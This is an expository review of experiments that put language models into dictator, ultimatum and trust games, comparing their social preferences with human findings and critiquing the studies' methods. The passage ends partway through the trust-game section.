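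For each trial, Ma randomly chose the model's temperature and a persona that combined nine characteristics from American surveys, including age, gender, education, race, income and occupation, with one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. In one version of the experiment the model played as this person, and in another it predicted what the person would do.

The design of the game was also randomized. The other player was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a stranger the dictator would never meet again. As in List's baseline, both players started with the same amount and the dictator received an extra sum, the stake. The dictator could only give in half of the designs and could also take in the other half. The model replied with an amount and an explanation.

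Ma kept only the replies in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 96 percent of trials and Qwen-2.5-7B in 5 percent, so the results for Qwen come from a small and possibly unusual part of its output.

Most models' gifts clustered at zero and at half of the stake. Human gifts also peak at these points, but the models gave few of the amounts in between. The cluster at zero differs clearly from Einwiller and colleagues' results, possibly because Ma's recipients already had money and would still have some if the dictator gave nothing. The personas may also have contributed.

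To find out what moved the gifts, Ma fitted a regression for each model:

share of stake transferred = constant + persona effects + framing effects + effects of word types in the explanation + error

Ma then compared the direction of each effect with findings from human studies. Llama-3.1-405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors and GPT-4o on 2. When asked to predict a person's choice, GPT-4o matched on 4. Ma added a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, as a check, but it was no more human-like.

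The situation had the most consistent effect across models. Eight of the ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, as people do. The effects of personas varied much more. A higher household income raised giving in the Gemma and Llama models and lowered it in the Phi and Qwen models. In Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-405B, personality types affected giving roughly as they do in people, but they had no significant effect in GPT-4o. Ma concludes that assigning a human-like identity to a model does not produce human-like behaviour, and that models should not replace human participants.

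For these models the conclusion seems right. A researcher who used them to simulate rich and poor donors could get opposite answers depending on which company's model they picked, and bigger models were not reliably better. The 14-point score is harder to interpret because it counts the absence of an effect as a failure, and a developer may have trained a model not to treat people differently by race or income. Ma raises this as a possible explanation for GPT-4o's low score, and also warns that the human benchmark comes largely from Western, educated and relatively rich populations.

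The regression could understate how much the personas mattered. If a persona led a model to write more warmly and also to give more, the word types in its explanation would absorb some of the persona's effect. A regression without the explanations would have been a cleaner test, since Ma assigned the personas at random.

### What the taking version shows about models

Ma's experiment is also a test of the taking game on models. The option to take lowered the average transfer in most of them, which Ma's results describe as close to the human pattern. (The discussion later lists giving versus taking among the framings to which models responded inconsistently.)

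A fall in the average doesn't show whether models follow the cue that List identified, because the average can fall even when just as many replies give money. Suppose that half of a model's replies give nothing and half give 50 percent of the stake, for an average of 25 percent. If taking is then allowed, and the replies that gave nothing switch to taking 50 percent while the others stay the same, the average drops to zero. The Fehr–Schmidt model also predicts this pattern. To test for List's cue, researchers need to compare the share of replies that give a positive amount in each version, ideally with identical starting payoffs.

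Capraro and colleagues examined the share of people who give something, but they asked GPT-4 to predict human choices rather than play the games itself. It predicted that 77 percent of people would give in the standard games and 56 percent in eight games with an option to take. GPT-4 was right that the option to take reduces giving, but it badly overestimated how much people would give when they had that option. On average it expected them to give 18 percent in the taking games, when they actually took 17 percent. The forecast shows that a model can contain some information about the effect, but not whether its own choices would shift in the same way.

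### A model that always gives half

Consider a model that gives $50 out of $100 every time. Inequality aversion is an obvious explanation. For gifts up to $50, the Fehr–Schmidt model gives the dictator a utility of

U = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g)

and any β above 0.5 leads to an even split. Even if this explanation is correct, the reply only shows that β lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. A thousand identical replies wouldn't narrow the range.

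The model may instead have learned a convention that people split money equally. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory of this kind for human dictators, in which departing from the equal split has a psychological cost. The cost depends on how strongly a person tends to follow rules and on how far they depart from this one. In a simple linear version, with φ (phi) for the tendency to follow rules, utility is

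U = (100 − g) − φ(50 − g)

If φ is twice β, this is the same equation as the one above. The two theories then make identical predictions for every gift up to half, so standard dictator games cannot distinguish between them.

A third explanation is that the model is complying with an implied request. Developers train models to give people what they ask for, and "Decide how to divide $100" could be read as a request for a fair division, much like a question about how two friends should share a bill. The model could then divide the money fairly without any concern about payoffs. Einwiller and colleagues list a reliance on fairness as a "safe or normative answer" among the possible causes of their results.

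Zhang and colleagues' persona results don't distinguish between these explanations. As a "generous" decision maker, Llama gave about half the money, although it could have given the other $50 too. The model may have learned that a generous answer is an equal one, but an inequality-averse player would also give half. Llama gave less as a "selfish" decision maker, which shows that it follows instructions and is compatible with all three explanations.

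Changing the game gives more leverage. Here is what each explanation predicts for a model that gives $50 in the standard version:

| Version of the game | Inequality aversion | Convention of halving the sum | Compliance with an implied request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Each dollar given becomes $4 | $20 | $50 | Depends on the wording |
| The recipient already has $40 | $30 | $50 | Depends on the wording |

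In the second version, a gift of $20 leaves both players with $80, and in the third, a gift of $30 leaves both with $70. Zhang and colleagues ran a version with the $4 multiplier, but they used it to test an intervention on the model's internal activity and did not try to separate these motives.

Even small changes to the sum can help distinguish inequality aversion from a rule of splitting equally. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses whole-dollar sums from $5 to $15 in its dictator game, and six of the eleven can't be halved in whole dollars. With $7, an inequality-averse player should give $3 and keep $4, because giving $4 would leave the same $1 gap and the player would get less. A rule of splitting equally doesn't determine who gets the extra dollar.

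None of these tests is decisive. A model might have learned to equalise final payoffs as a convention, in which case it would give $20 and $30 without disliking inequality. Letting the model take money from the recipient as well as give it could separate inequality aversion from compliance, because the added option should not change an inequality-averse giver's choice but might change which response the prompt seems to call for. Researchers can also use menus of fixed payoffs, which often don't include an equal split.

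## Choosing between fixed allocations

With a menu of fixed allocations, the chooser picks one of the listed pairs of payoffs instead of dividing a sum, so the researcher decides which motives favour which option. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) gave language models six such menus from Charness and Rabin's experiments. They call a model used this way *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, and want it to help researchers study people.

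The first draft used versions of GPT-3. A revision from February 2026 covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model, each of which was given every menu 100 times. Llama tended to choose the larger payoff for itself, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. The models' choices were quite different from those of the human participants, even though the original paper is almost certainly in their training data.

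When Horton and colleagues told a model that it cared only about its own payoff, only about the total payoff or only about fairness, it nearly always chose accordingly. The main exception was a choice between giving the model 200 points and the other player 800, or giving both nothing. Llama and DeepSeek took the unequal option even when told that they cared only about fairness. A Fehr–Schmidt chooser would prefer the equal option, which destroys all the points, if α were above one third.

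Horton and colleagues then mixed the three types in whatever proportions best matched the human choices. The fairness type got no weight in three of the four models and 10 percent in GPT-4o. They tested the mixtures on Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where one player can either take a fixed allocation or let the other player choose. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 without instructions to 0.094, so the typical error fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large. The improvement comes from instructions the researchers chose, so it isn't evidence about what the models prefer without them.

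### One menu, several motives

Suppose a model has to choose between B1, which gives both players 400 points, and B2, which gives the model 600 and the other player 200. Leng and Yuan score every such pair of allocations on four motives. The score is +1 if the motive favours B1, −1 if it favours B2 and 0 if neither.

- Self-interest compares the model's own payoffs. B2 pays it 600 instead of 400, so the score is −1.
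- Competition compares the model's lead over the other player. The lead is 400 in B2 and zero in B1, so the score is −1.
- Difference aversion compares the size of the gap, whoever is ahead. B1 has no gap, so the score is +1.
- Social welfare compares the totals. Both are 800, so the score is 0.

Of the four motives, only difference aversion can explain why a language model would pick B1. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, B1 is worth 400 and B2 is worth 600 − 400β, so the chooser takes B1 only if β is above 0.5.

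This is no more precise than an even split in the dictator game, but different menus have different thresholds. The table shows four menus from Leng and Yuan's grid, with the model's payoff first.

| Equal option | Other option | Self-interest | Competition | Difference aversion | Social welfare | A Fehr–Schmidt chooser takes the equal option if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400, 400 | 600, 200 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | β > 1/2 |
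| 400, 400 | 600, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | β > 1/3 |
| 200, 200 | 600, 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | β > 2/3 |
| 400, 400 | 400, 600 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | α > 0 |

A model that chooses the equal option over 600 and 200, but not when the equal option gives 200 each, has a β between 1/2 and 2/3.

The two standard theories predict different choices from the menu in the last row. An inequality-averse chooser refuses to let the other player have 600, while a Charness–Rabin chooser who cares at all about the total payoff allows it, because doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff.

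A model that looks for the equal option would choose it in all four rows, and so would a strongly inequality-averse model. Menus without an equal option help distinguish the two. If one option gives the chooser 600 and the other player 0, and the second gives them 400 and 200, a Fehr–Schmidt chooser with β above 0.5 takes the second, while a rule of picking equal payoffs doesn't determine a choice.

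### Eight models on 240 menus

Leng and Yuan combine each model's 1,200 choices in a regression:

a = b₀ + b₁·(self-interest) + b₂·(competition) + b₃·(difference aversion) + b₄·(social welfare) + error

Here a is +1 for B1 and −1 for B2. When a score changes from −1 to +1, the predicted value of a rises by twice the score's coefficient, so the predicted probability of choosing B1 rises by the coefficient. A coefficient of 0.4 therefore means that this probability rises by 40 percentage points.

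A model that always took the higher payoff for itself would have a self-interest coefficient of 1. Most of the eight models scored below that, and all but LLaMA 2 13B put some weight on social welfare. Competition had little effect in most of them. Difference aversion reached 0.4 to 0.5 in LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B but was usually weaker than self-interest or social welfare. The more capable GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than their smaller or older relatives, while the more capable LLaMA models were more self-interested than theirs. The GPT and Mistral trends each rest on only two models. All eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

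A self-interest coefficient below 1 is weak evidence of social preferences on its own, because mistakes also lower it. A selfish model that picked the wrong option one time in ten would score 0.8. The positive coefficients on the other motives are more informative, but their labels can mislead because the regression has no variable for the payoff of whoever is worst off, which is central to Charness and Rabin's theory. Across the 240 menus, someone who always took the option with the higher minimum payoff, and tossed a coin when the minimums were equal, would score about 0.53 on social welfare, 0.43 on difference aversion, 0.29 on self-interest and −0.16 on competition. A moderate social-welfare coefficient therefore doesn't establish that a model responds to the total payoff.

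The scores also record which option a motive favours, but not by how much. In the second and third rows of the table, a purely inequality-averse chooser with β = 0.5 takes the equal option only when it has the larger total. The regression would count part of this pattern as concern for social welfare.

To test the effect of group identity, Leng and Yuan let each coefficient change when the prompt places both players in the same group. The effect was substantial only in GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B, the two models they describe as the strongest. Sharing a group raised the social-welfare coefficient by 0.19 in GPT-4 and 0.40 in LLaMA 3 70B, and greatly reduced self-interest in both. Some other models shifted slightly in the same direction.

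The models may have responded to group membership for reasons other than the well-known human tendency to favour one's own group. The rest of the prompt is mostly rules and numbers, so a sentence about group membership stands out as something that is supposed to matter. The regression also has a single indicator for a shared group, so each coefficient averages over coloured slips, painters, home towns and schools. A model that favoured people from its assigned home town but ignored the slips could get the same coefficient as one that responded mildly to all four kinds of group.

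### Instruments designed for people

Economists and psychologists have more targeted ways to measure distributional preferences. Abels and colleagues test models with a set of 15 elicitation instruments that draws on the three described here.

Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving. Suppose a participant has 60 tokens to keep or pass on. If a kept token is worth k points to her and a passed token is worth m points to the other player, her options lie on the budget line

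x/k + y/m = 60

where x and y are the two payoffs. Giving the other player one point costs her k/m points. A selfish person passes nothing at any price. Someone who wants equal payoffs passes 30 tokens when k and m are both 1, only 15 when a passed token is worth 3 points, and 45 when a kept token is worth 3. Someone who wants the largest total does the opposite. They pass everything when a passed token is worth 3 and nothing when a kept token is.

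These budgets show how a chooser trades off their own payoff against the other person's, and whether they favour equality or a larger total payoff. They can't distinguish envy from selfishness, because taking points from the other player on a downward-sloping budget line always gives the chooser more.

Social value orientation (SVO) scores come from a slider that Murphy and colleagues introduced in 2011. The options in each of its six questions lie along a line, with payoffs between 15 and 100. The score is an angle:

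SVO = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

The endpoints of the six lines lie on a circle centred on 50 points for each player, which is why the formula subtracts 50. A purely selfish person scores around 0°, and someone whose choices average 80 for each player scores 45°. Scores above 22.45° usually count as prosocial.

The angle doesn't show why someone gives weight to the other person's payoff. Someone who always minimises the gap between the two payoffs scores about 37.5°, while someone who always maximises their total can score anywhere from about 37° to 53°. Researchers need the slider's supplementary questions to distinguish these motives. Saponara and colleagues found that language models' scores also depended on the order of the options.

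Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test (2015) has two lists of binary choices. Each choice is between the same equal allocation, such as 400 points for each player, and an unequal alternative. The alternative gives the other player 600 points in the first list and 200 in the second. Within each list, the chooser's own payoff from the alternative rises in small steps, say from 360 to 440, and the researcher notes where the chooser switches to the alternative.

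Refusing 420 for oneself and 600 for the other player means giving up 20 points to keep them from getting ahead. Accepting 380 and 600 means giving up 20 points to help them. In the second list, refusing 420 and 200 means giving up 20 points to protect the other player from a loss. The test measures attitudes to being behind and being ahead separately, without assuming a formula for utility. People who are inequality-averse protect the other player when they are ahead themselves and hold the other player back when they are behind. Altruists help the other player in both positions, and spiteful people harm the other player in both.

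The test assumes that people switch only once in each list, since the alternative keeps getting better for them. People can check this because they see the whole list, but a model that answers each row in a separate conversation can't. It may therefore switch back and forth, in which case the test would give no clear score for its attitude.

### Estimating inequality aversion from offers

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, Federal Reserve Board, January 2026) estimates the Fehr–Schmidt parameters directly. It uses the dictator game but treats each offer as a choice from a list of fixed allocations, spaced a tenth of the pot apart. The models tested are all open-weight, and most are fairly small.

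Most of the models offered close to half. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing in the basic game, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The size of the pot made almost no difference. Cook and colleagues model the utility of offering a share p as

v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0)

and assume that the probability of an offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ (lambda) measures noise. (They swap the letters α and β. This section keeps Fehr and Schmidt's convention, in which β is aversion to being ahead.)

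The table gives some of the model estimates, converted from logarithms. The human averages come from a version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) that has a slightly lower value for being behind than the version Fehr and Charness quote.

| Chooser | β (being ahead) | α (being behind) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
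| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Average person | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could estimate except Maverick is notably more inequality-averse than people typically are. But a β above 1 is a strange result, because it means that a player who is ahead would throw away their own money just to reduce the gap. Fehr and Schmidt rule out this behavior, and Cook and colleagues never gave the models that option.

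The formula itself may be responsible. Below an even split, utility rises with the offer at a rate of 2β − 1, and above it utility falls at a rate of 1 + 2α. The probabilities depend only on these two rates divided by λ, so the offers provide only two numbers for estimating α, β and λ. For Phi 4, the estimates imply exactly the same probabilities as a β of 0.99 and an α of 0.66 with half as much noise. A researcher can tell from the offers whether β is above 0.5, because that determines whether offers near half are more likely than offers near zero, but can't tell how far above 0.5 it is without fixing the noise or varying the price of giving.

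Cook and colleagues also seem to have used the wrong human benchmark. They compare the models' aversion to being ahead with a human value of about 0.42, but an earlier version of the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi gives 0.426 for being behind and 0.290 for being ahead. Using the lower figure would widen the gap between models and people, so the conclusion that most of these models have a higher β than the average person still holds, though the sizes in the table aren't reliable.

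A model that never varies its answer has no usable estimate. Cook and colleagues had to leave out Gemma 3 for this reason. *LLM economicus?* (2024), by Ross, Kim and Lo, reports a similar problem in fitting the same two parameters to ultimatum games. LLaMA 2 13B rejected every offer, which made its α too large to plot.

### Changing the offers with prompts and internal vectors

Cook and colleagues' dictator game unusually lets the other player reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps everything. Phi 4 explained one offer by noting that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3 wrote that it was betting on acceptance. A rejection leaves the dictator better off in this game, so both models may have mistaken it for the ultimatum game.

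Offers also depended on whether the model advised the dictator or played the dictator, although the payoffs were the same in both roles. As an adviser, Mistral Small 3.1 suggested an offer near zero. Its offer was 43 percentage points higher when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to play the dictator. Llama 4 Scout behaved similarly.

Next, the researchers disguised the game while keeping its mathematical structure, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a currency trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price, so he or she earns most by offering no discount. The models shifted towards offering no discount, and both Llama 4 models shifted entirely to offering none.

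People are also often less generous in markets, so this shift doesn't prove that the original offers were meaningless. But a purely distributional preference depends only on who gets how much, which the disguise didn't change. The Fehr–Schmidt estimates from the undisguised game therefore poorly predict the same models' behaviour in the disguised one. Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise worked partly by drawing the models away from what they had learned about the academic literature.

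Personas had much less effect. Each of the 60 personas was a fictional profile with details such as age, occupation and place of residence. Differences between the profiles explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but under 6 percent in each of the other models analysed. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, still offered 45 percent and justified the offer with her professional values.

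Because the models are open-weight, Cook and colleagues could also alter their internal activations. They gave a model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one describing "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent", and computed a control vector from the difference in activations between the two. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model processes a new prompt pushes its output towards self-interest, and subtracting it pushes the output towards fairness.

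The researchers built the vector from the currency-trading version, yet it also shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal offers when they applied the vector strongly enough. So the models have an internal direction that influences sharing in more than one setting. But the researchers choose how strongly to apply the vector, so the experiment doesn't show how fair a model would be by default in a new setting.

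### Consistent choices and concern for others

Before fitting a utility function, a researcher can check whether any utility function could explain the choices. Under the standard definition, given in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), someone who chooses one allocation when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one they chose. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids cycles in these preferences where at least one step is strict. A step is strict if the rejected allocation would have cost less than the whole budget.

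In one of the two unequal budgets from the token example, a chooser has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her if she keeps it and 3 points to the other player if she passes it. She passes 10, which gives her 50 points and the other player 30. She could have chosen 30 points for herself and 50 for the other player by keeping 30 tokens, passing about 17 and leaving 13 unused, so she appears to prefer the first split.

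Then the values switch, and each kept token is worth 3 points. She passes 50 tokens, which gives her 30 points and the other player 50. She could have had 50 points and given the other player 30 by keeping about 17 tokens and passing 30, again with 13 left over. She has chosen each allocation over the other even though the rejected one required fewer tokens, which violates GARP. According to a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, no continuous utility function that increases with both payoffs can explain these two choices.

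The usual score for such violations is the critical cost efficiency index, the largest fraction to which the budgets can shrink in these comparisons without leaving a contradiction. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. This chooser scores 0.78, because the rejected allocation costs about 47 of the 60 tokens each time.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, applied this test to GPT. The model made 25 budget decisions in each of several domains, including risk, time and sharing with another person. Its choices were highly consistent, and its scores sometimes exceeded those of human participants, although the results depended on how the choices were presented. The test is fairly demanding, because someone choosing at random across 25 budgets would almost certainly contradict themselves.

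But a high consistency score only means that the choices could have come from some stable ranking of allocations, which may put no weight on the other person. A model that kept every token at every price would score 1, and so would one that always equalised payoffs or always maximised the total.

A model could also get a perfect score by always passing half the tokens, without taking into account what a token is worth to anyone. On the two budgets above, this rule gives allocations of 30 and 90, then 90 and 30. Neither allocation was affordable when the other was chosen, so the choices are consistent.

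The same caution applies when Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because the models offer the same share whatever the size of the pot. A fixed habit of offering half would produce the same result.

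## Ultimatum games, trust games and tests of reciprocity

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the responder can reject the proposer's offer, in which case both get nothing. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with this game in 1982.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) cites experiments in which responders often reject offers of less than 20 percent.

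In the Fehr–Schmidt model, accepting 20 out of 100 gives a responder a utility of

20 − α(80 − 20) = 20 − 60α

and rejecting gives her zero, so she rejects only if α exceeds one third. If she would accept 30, her α must be below three quarters, because accepting is then worth 30 − 40α.

Offers are harder to interpret because a high offer can reflect generosity, fear of rejection, or both. Suppose a selfish proposer dividing 100 thinks that responders accept 20 half of the time and 40 in 95 percent of cases. Offering 20 earns her 0.5 × 80 = 40 on average, and offering 40 earns her 0.95 × 60 = 57. She therefore offers 40, as a generous proposer might.

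A dictator game with the same sum helps separate the two motives, since nobody can reject the gift. If a model gives 10 percent as a dictator and offers 40 percent as a proposer, the extra 30 percentage points are probably a response to the risk of rejection. This subtraction is only a rough measure, because a dictator with β above 0.5 already gives half and has no reason to offer more as a proposer. Her difference is zero even if she fully understands the risk. A negative difference is harder to explain, because the risk of rejection is never a reason to offer less.

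### Ten models as dictators and proposers

Polachek and colleagues made this comparison for ten models. They took their instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India, where the sum ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410 at the time). The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a 200,000-rupee sum, and in half of the prompts they told the model that it already owned 493 rupees. They collected 150 replies for each combination of game, wealth and sum.

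The table averages their results across the five sums. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

| Model | Dictator gift (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | −5 |
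| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 | −11 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 | −30 |

(It isn't certain which versions two of these models were. The appendix gives the identifiers of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for the models that the paper calls Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.)

Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to distinguish a game with possible retaliation from one without it. But those five did distinguish the games, some very sharply, by offering less when the other player could refuse, which is the wrong direction. GPT-4 gave almost exactly half as a dictator at every sum, so it had little room to raise its offer, yet it cut its offer by more than half in the ultimatum game.

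The prompts may explain the negative differences between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts. Andersen and colleagues worded their instructions to draw low offers from proposers, and Polachek and colleagues kept that wording. Their ultimatum prompt includes five sentences explaining that a money-maximizing responder should accept anything and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator prompt recommends the minimum in only two sentences. A model that tends to follow advice in its prompt would probably offer less where the advice is longer and better argued. But a proposer who fully believed the advice would only stop fearing rejection, which would lower the offer to the dictator gift and no further. I'd therefore treat the negative differences as effects of wording until somebody repeats the comparison without the advice in either prompt.

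The positive differences between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts also depend on the sum. GPT-5.1 offered 43 percent of 2,000 rupees as a proposer and gave 13 percent as a dictator, a gap of 30 percentage points. At 200,000 rupees, the gap was about one point. Testing a single sum would have given a misleading estimate of how much the risk of rejection affects this model's offers.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the selfish player of economic theory. It gave practically nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. In its chains of thought, it considers how little it can offer without being rejected, and it mentions the ultimatum game by name and what humans typically offer. Its higher offers may therefore partly reflect what it has learned about the published experiments.

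### The comparison with human proposers

The 458 human proposers in the Indian experiment offered 19 percent of the sum on average. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than people did at every sum people had faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro always offered less, and the other four models offered more than the human average at some sums and less at others.

The human figure of 19 percent is unusually low because people followed advice in the instructions. GPT-5.1's 45 percent is far above it but close to the 40 percent that people offer in most experiments. Using identical instructions is still the right way to compare models with people, but a model that doesn't follow the advice can look too generous. Andersen and colleagues ran no dictator game, so there is no human equivalent of the difference in the table.

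People offered a smaller share as the sum grew, from 24 percent of 20 rupees to 12 percent of 20,000, although only 24 proposers faced the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily. For most of the other models, the share went up and down. Kimi K1.5 offered 0.5 percent of 200 rupees, 19 percent of 2,000 and 0.5 percent of 20,000, and it's hard to think of a preference that would produce this pattern.

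Prior wealth made no significant difference to people. It lowered the offers of nine models, by about 15 points in GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5.

Polachek and colleagues also tested a second version of the ultimatum prompt. Both versions opened with an instruction to respond as a human, and the second repeated it near the end with "Respond as if you are human". The repetition raised offers by 30 points in Kimi K1.5, 21 in Opus 4.1 and 15 in GPT-4, and lowered them by 7 in Sonnet 4.5, which then offered exactly 30 percent every time. It changed Kimi K1.5's offers about as much as switching between the two games did.

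### Human and AI opponents

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, dropped the laboratory instructions and asked six models short, direct questions. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, its opponent was either a person or another AI, and the sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The models played both proposer and responder, and as responders they stated the lowest share they would accept.

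If the smallest share a responder will accept is s, the Fehr–Schmidt model implies that α = s/(1 − 2s). The last column of the table gives the α calculated from each language model's average minimum.

| Model | Average offer (%) | Average minimum accepted (%) | Implied α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33 | 16 | 0.25 |
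| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 47 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 36 | 1.3 |

These averages combine very different answers. Llama 3.2 3B set a minimum of at least half in most settings but accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI. If α were a stable trait, it could not be near zero in one setting and very large in the others. The value for Mistral is also sensitive to small changes in the minimum, because α grows without limit as the minimum approaches half. A minimum of 45 percent implies an α of 4.5, and 49 percent implies 24.5.

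Some of the variation may come from a change of verb in the prompts. The question is what share "I should accept" when the model advises a person, which calls for a recommendation, but what share "you would accept" when it plays for itself, which calls for a prediction.

Offers depended heavily on the opponent's identity. Averaged over the other conditions, DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma offered 24 points less. Llama 3.3 70B hardly distinguished between the two, but its own role had a strong effect. It offered more than 90 percent of $10 when playing for itself and recommended about 20 percent when acting as an adviser.

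A higher offer to a person than to an AI could reflect more concern for people, or a belief that people are more likely to refuse a low offer. Araujo and Uhlig can't separate these explanations because they did not run a dictator game. Running one with both kinds of recipient would help, because recipients can't refuse the offer, so a difference caused only by fear of rejection should disappear.

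The effect of the stakes also depended on the opponent. DeepSeek's offers fell by about five percentage points on average for each tenfold increase in the sum, but nearly all of this came from one of the four settings, in which DeepSeek played for itself against an AI. There, its fitted offer dropped from 54 percent of $10 to 6 percent of $10,000. Against a person, it offered half at every sum.

Araujo and Uhlig describe the models as heterogeneous but predictable, since their fullest regression explains 84 to 94 percent of the variation in four of the six models' answers. That regression has eight coefficients for 16 prompts, and each model answered the same prompts dozens of times. It shows that these four models answer a given prompt consistently, but not that anyone could predict their answers to a new one.

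### Offers above half

The most surprising result is that some language models routinely offered more than half. Neither of the standard models of distributional preferences predicts this. Above an even split, each extra dollar offered costs the proposer money and widens the gap between the players, so an inequality-averse proposer would not offer it. The Charness–Rabin model doesn't predict it either, because offering more lowers the proposer's payoff, which is already the smaller of the two, and leaves the total unchanged.

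Fear of rejection is also a poor explanation. In one reply, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI the other $9, to make acceptance more likely. That offer earns the person at most $1. An even split earns $5 if accepted, so the $9 offer earns more on average only if the AI would refuse an even split more than 80 percent of the time.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the training that makes models helpful and polite has made them too accommodating. This is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions that lack this training. Ambiguous wording may also explain some of the generous offers. The task describes a sum "to distribute between yourself and a person", but the reply format asks for an amount to "keep" and an amount to "distribute", so the same verb refers first to the whole sum and then to the other player's share. A model that enters $10 under "distribute"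 and zero under "keep" might be giving everything away or restating the sum. Some of the generous offers were deliberate in the sense that Mistral's explanation gives reasons for them, but a clearer label would show how many were.

### How much money the proposers gave up

Araujo and Uhlig also calculate how much of the attainable payoff each proposer lost. They assume that human responders accept offers of 25 percent or more, and that an AI responder accepts offers of at least the average minimum the same model stated for itself in that setting. A proposer with $100 can therefore earn at most $75 from a human responder. Offering $50 loses a third of that, offering $90 loses 87 percent, and offering $20 loses everything because the responder refuses.

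When the models played for themselves against a person, the calculated losses were 97 percent of the attainable payoff for Llama 3.3 70B, 80 percent for Gemma and 60 percent for GPT-5 mini. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not maximize their expected payoff and see this as further possible evidence that alignment training has gone too far.

But a loss can come from stinginess as well as generosity. DeepSeek lost 100 percent when it advised a person against an AI, because it recommended offering about 10 percent and its own stated minimum was higher at every sum. GPT-5 mini offered a person roughly 18 percent on average, below the assumed 25 percent, so many of its losses must also come from offers that were too low. As an adviser against an AI, the same model lost 96 percent even though its recommended offer and its stated minimum both averaged around 1 percent. In that range,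 an offer only a few cents too low turns a nearly perfect deal into a total loss. Llama 3.3 70B's very high losses do reflect giving money away, but the measure as a whole can't be used to score generosity.

### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. A sender receives $10 and can pass any part of it to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, and a selfish sender who expects this sends nothing.

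Economists usually interpret sending as trust and returning as reciprocity, but both can have other causes. A selfish sender profits from sending if she expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount. Someone who expects nothing back may also send money, because each dollar she sends gives the receiver three. In the weighted-average form of the social preference models, she sends money if she puts a weight of more than one quarter on the receiver's payoff. A version in which the receiver can't return anything would measure this generosity separately, much as the dictator game does for ultimatum offers.

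Returning money doesn't require gratitude either. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, a study of three chatbots, both players start with 12 points and the sender can pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. An inequality-averse receiver who wants equal payoffs would return the following amounts:

| Points sent | Sender then has | Receiver then has | Return that equalizes payoffs | Share of receiver's points |
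| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 16 | 44% |
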